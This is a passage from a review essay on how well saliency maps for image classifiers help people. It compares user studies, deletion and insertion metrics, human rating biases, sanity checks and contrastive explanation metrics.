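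No map helped with the foxes, and Colin and colleagues suggest this is because saliency maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. A map can mark a fox's ear without showing whether the model responded to the ear's width or its pointed tip. To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Maps were less useful when those regions were more alike, and the fox regions were very alike. The evidence for this pattern comes largely from differences between three tasks, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a more faithful map wouldn't have helped with the foxes.

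### Deciding whether the model is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied a more practical task. Participants saw a photo with a ResNet-34 network's label and confidence, then accepted or rejected the label. Some groups also saw a saliency map. One group saw a map from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object without using the classifier, and another saw the three most similar training photos from the predicted class.

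In the main study, 320 non-experts each judged 30 test photos. The network had labelled a third of the photo pool correctly and a third wrongly, and the rest were adversarial photos, altered to make it fail. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet photos | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9 | 56.7 |
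| Map made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map didn't differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, people who saw maps from extremal perturbations, the method that searches for smooth masks, did significantly worse than people who saw no map.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on a normal mix of unaltered photos. For ImageNet, the network alone reached 80.8% with the best confidence threshold, people who saw only its confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw maps reached up to 88.8%. But maps made without the classifier helped too, so a map didn't need to contain information about the network to be useful. The maps may have helped by drawing attention to the object.

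The researchers then checked whether automatic scores predicted which maps would help. Across photos, they correlated people's accuracy with three measures of the map's overlap with a box around the object. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbations on both collections.

These measures test plausibility, so the result is not evidence about deletion or insertion. The correlations are also likely to be too low. The 161 ImageNet participants were split into five groups and each saw 30 of the 450 photos, so only about two people saw each photo with each kind of explanation. A photo's accuracy was therefore usually 0, 50 or 100%, which is too crude to produce strong correlations.

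Nguyen and colleagues couldn't compare smooth maps with noisy ones, because they had dropped raw gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot in which those maps seemed too noisy to be useful. Given the results for leaves, dropping them may have been premature for dog breeds, which can also differ in fine detail.

### Recognising the part that a map selects

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues compared people and a network on the same task. They used 60 photos of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and blacked out all but 5% of each. They chose the visible part using where people had looked, where people had drawn, Grad-CAM or XRAI. XRAI divides a photo into regions along its visible edges and ranks the regions using integrated gradients.

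Participants saw a label such as "desert", then a masked photo, and decided as quickly as possible whether the two matched. Each of the two experiments had 24 participants. In the second, a wrong label always came from a similar category, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. Afterwards, 32 of the participants rated from 1 to 10 how well each visible part showed its category. The table gives error rates from the second experiment, with ratings in brackets.

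| Source of the visible 5% | Objects | Rooms | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% (9.4) | 6.2% (7.0) | 12.9% (7.2) |
| Drawing | 4.2% (9.7) | 9.0% (6.8) | 10.4% (7.0) |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% (6.7) | 6.0% (7.2) | 15.0% (7.0) |
| XRAI | 7.5% (8.6) | 16.2% (4.5) | 19.4% (5.7) |

Reaction times mostly followed the same pattern. People were faster with Grad-CAM for rooms (976 milliseconds, against 1,292 with XRAI) and faster with XRAI for objects (947 milliseconds, against 1,059 with Grad-CAM). In dining rooms, Grad-CAM tended to show the dishes on the table, whereas XRAI often showed chair seats or table legs, which could belong to an office. For lighthouses, though, Grad-CAM often showed the base and missed the more recognisable top.

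The source of the visible part had a much larger effect on ratings (partial η² of 0.90) than on errors (0.47) or reaction times (0.41). Ratings and performance differed between sources in the same direction, but the differences were more consistent in the ratings.

The researchers then gave the same masked photos to ResNet-152, the network that Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining, which amounts to one step of an insertion test with a black fill. For objects, the correct category was among the network's top five answers 50% of the time with XRAI and 30% with Grad-CAM, so both people and the network did better with XRAI. For rooms, the correct category was never in the network's top five with any source. Once about 25% or more of each photo was visible, the network did best on rooms with XRAI, although people had done worst with it at 5%.

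People and the network differed most on the parts that humans chose. For objects, the network's top-five accuracy was 80% with drawings but 35% with gaze, while people did about equally well with both. Müller and colleagues suspect that the gaze masks, which can break up into scattered blobs, reduced the network's accuracy but not people's. If so, an insertion test would give a map a lower score for fragmentation that people can easily ignore.

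*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) adapted Peek-a-boom, an online guessing game, to compare saliency methods. According to Müller and colleagues' summary, people classified photos more accurately from connected regions than from pixelated ones, and ranking the methods by people's accuracy didn't match the automatic scores. Smoother maps therefore help when people have to recognise what a map leaves visible. But smoothness made no difference in the leaf experiment, where people had to predict a model's behaviour.

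### What people reward when they rate maps

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked 200 people to rate Grad-CAM maps for photos of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. They compared the ratings with masks that combined ten other people's markings. The correlation was only 0.43, and nobody rated any map below 3, even when it marked just one of several animals in the photo.

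Raters showed signs of two biases. In a separate round of ratings, LIME's blocky maps got lower ratings than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the maps' measured errors didn't account for the difference. Raters also seemed more forgiving when a map marked some background than when it missed part of the animal.

The evidence for the second bias is weaker than it looks. Mohseni and colleagues fitted lines relating each map's error to its rating, with slopes of −0.12 for marked background and −0.31 for missed parts. But the line for marked background started about half as high (0.27 against 0.53), so its slope would probably have been shallower anyway. Dividing the size of each slope by its line's starting value gives 0.46 and 0.58, which are much closer.

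If the bias is real, it favours smooth maps that extend into the background over precise maps that mark only part of the object, even when the model relied only on that part.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* provides the most direct recent comparison of noisy and smooth maps. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated raw gradient maps from three networks on a scale from 1 to 5. The first network had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses altered images to make a network harder to fool, and the third combined adversarial training with built-in smoothing. The last two columns are for CIFAR-10, one of the study's two image collections.

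| Network | Gives enough information | Trust in the classification | ROAD score (higher is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 0.20 | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 0.23 | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training and smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 0.24 | 80.8% |

Nearly all of the increase in trust came with adversarial training. Smoothing added only 0.06, though it had a larger effect on whether people felt they had enough information. Participants trusted the most accurate network least. The other two networks resisted attacks much better, which could justify some extra trust, but participants couldn't have known that from the maps. The ratings therefore show that cleaner maps increase trust, but not that people were right to trust those networks more.

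### Can people judge a map by looking at it?

Despite these biases, Englebert and colleagues argue that visual assessment "remains the golden standard" for comparing saliency methods, partly because deletion and insertion create unnatural images. They also argue that the scores can mislead when the methods are very different. Gradient methods look for pixels that strongly affect the output, so they can easily score well on deletion, but two of them scored very badly on insertion in this study.

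These are real weaknesses of the tests, but they don't show that judging maps by eye works better. Englebert and colleagues, for example, compare maps for a photo of oranges on which someone had drawn a smile. They praise their own method for marking the oranges and correctly leaving out the smile, whereas SmoothGrad seemed to give the smile more importance than the texture of the fruit. But leaving out the smile was correct only if the network didn't use it.

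Their argument is stronger when people use a map to judge the model. They describe a fracture detector for X-rays that seemed to rely on the plaster cast instead of the bone. A deletion score doesn't measure whether a cast is a good reason to diagnose a fracture, so someone who understands X-rays has to look at the map. But this only works if the map is accurate, and people can't determine that from how it looks.

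*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the weight randomisation test, warns against relying on visual assessment alone. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that some methods that fail the test still produce maps that look coherent and plausible.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a case from that research in which a network trained on handwritten digits with random labels could do no better than guess. For an image of a zero, most methods still gave maps very similar to those for a properly trained network. These maps might be partly accurate, because the image contains little besides the digit, and a network that memorised random labels would have to use the digit's strokes. But someone who saw a neat outline of the zero would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network had learned to recognise zeros.

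The user studies suggest that this can affect decisions. When Nguyen and colleagues showed people adversarial photos of dogs, adding a saliency map or similar training photos tended to make them agree with the network's wrong label. A map that highlights the dog looks reasonable whether or not the network has the breed right. The case against choosing between saliency methods by eye therefore seems stronger than the case for it.

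### Matching the test to the question

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the right test depends on what the user wants to know. Their taxonomy sorts questions by whether they ask about one answer ("Why a sports car?") or a contrast ("Why a sports car and not a convertible?"), and by whether they concern a specific class, such as sports cars, or a broader group, such as cars.

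A made-up example shows why contrasts need a different test. Suppose hiding two parts of a photo changes the model's probabilities as follows:

| Part hidden | Sports car | Convertible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Wheels | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Roof | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The deletion test ranks the wheels first, because hiding them lowers the score for "sports car" more. But in this example, the roof distinguishes a sports car from a convertible. One of the four new metrics therefore measures the probability of the alternative class, here "convertible", minus that of the predicted class as pixels disappear. The difference is −0.05 for the wheels and 0.45 for the roof, so a map that ranks the roof first scores higher.

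The argument is convincing in principle, but the experiments don't show that accepting it would change which method to use. Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods to each kind of question and tested them on four networks. Iterated integrated attributions, an extension of integrated gradients to a network's inner layers, came first on all four new metrics with every network. It also had the best ordinary deletion score wherever they reported one. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop that method.

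The taxonomy may help explain the results for foxes and dog breeds. People in those experiments needed to know why the model chose one similar-looking animal over another, but ordinary saliency maps explain one class at a time. A contrastive map might have been more useful, though it would have shown only where the difference was. Colin and colleagues didn't test contrastive maps, and Elisha and colleagues didn't test whether their metrics predict what helps people.
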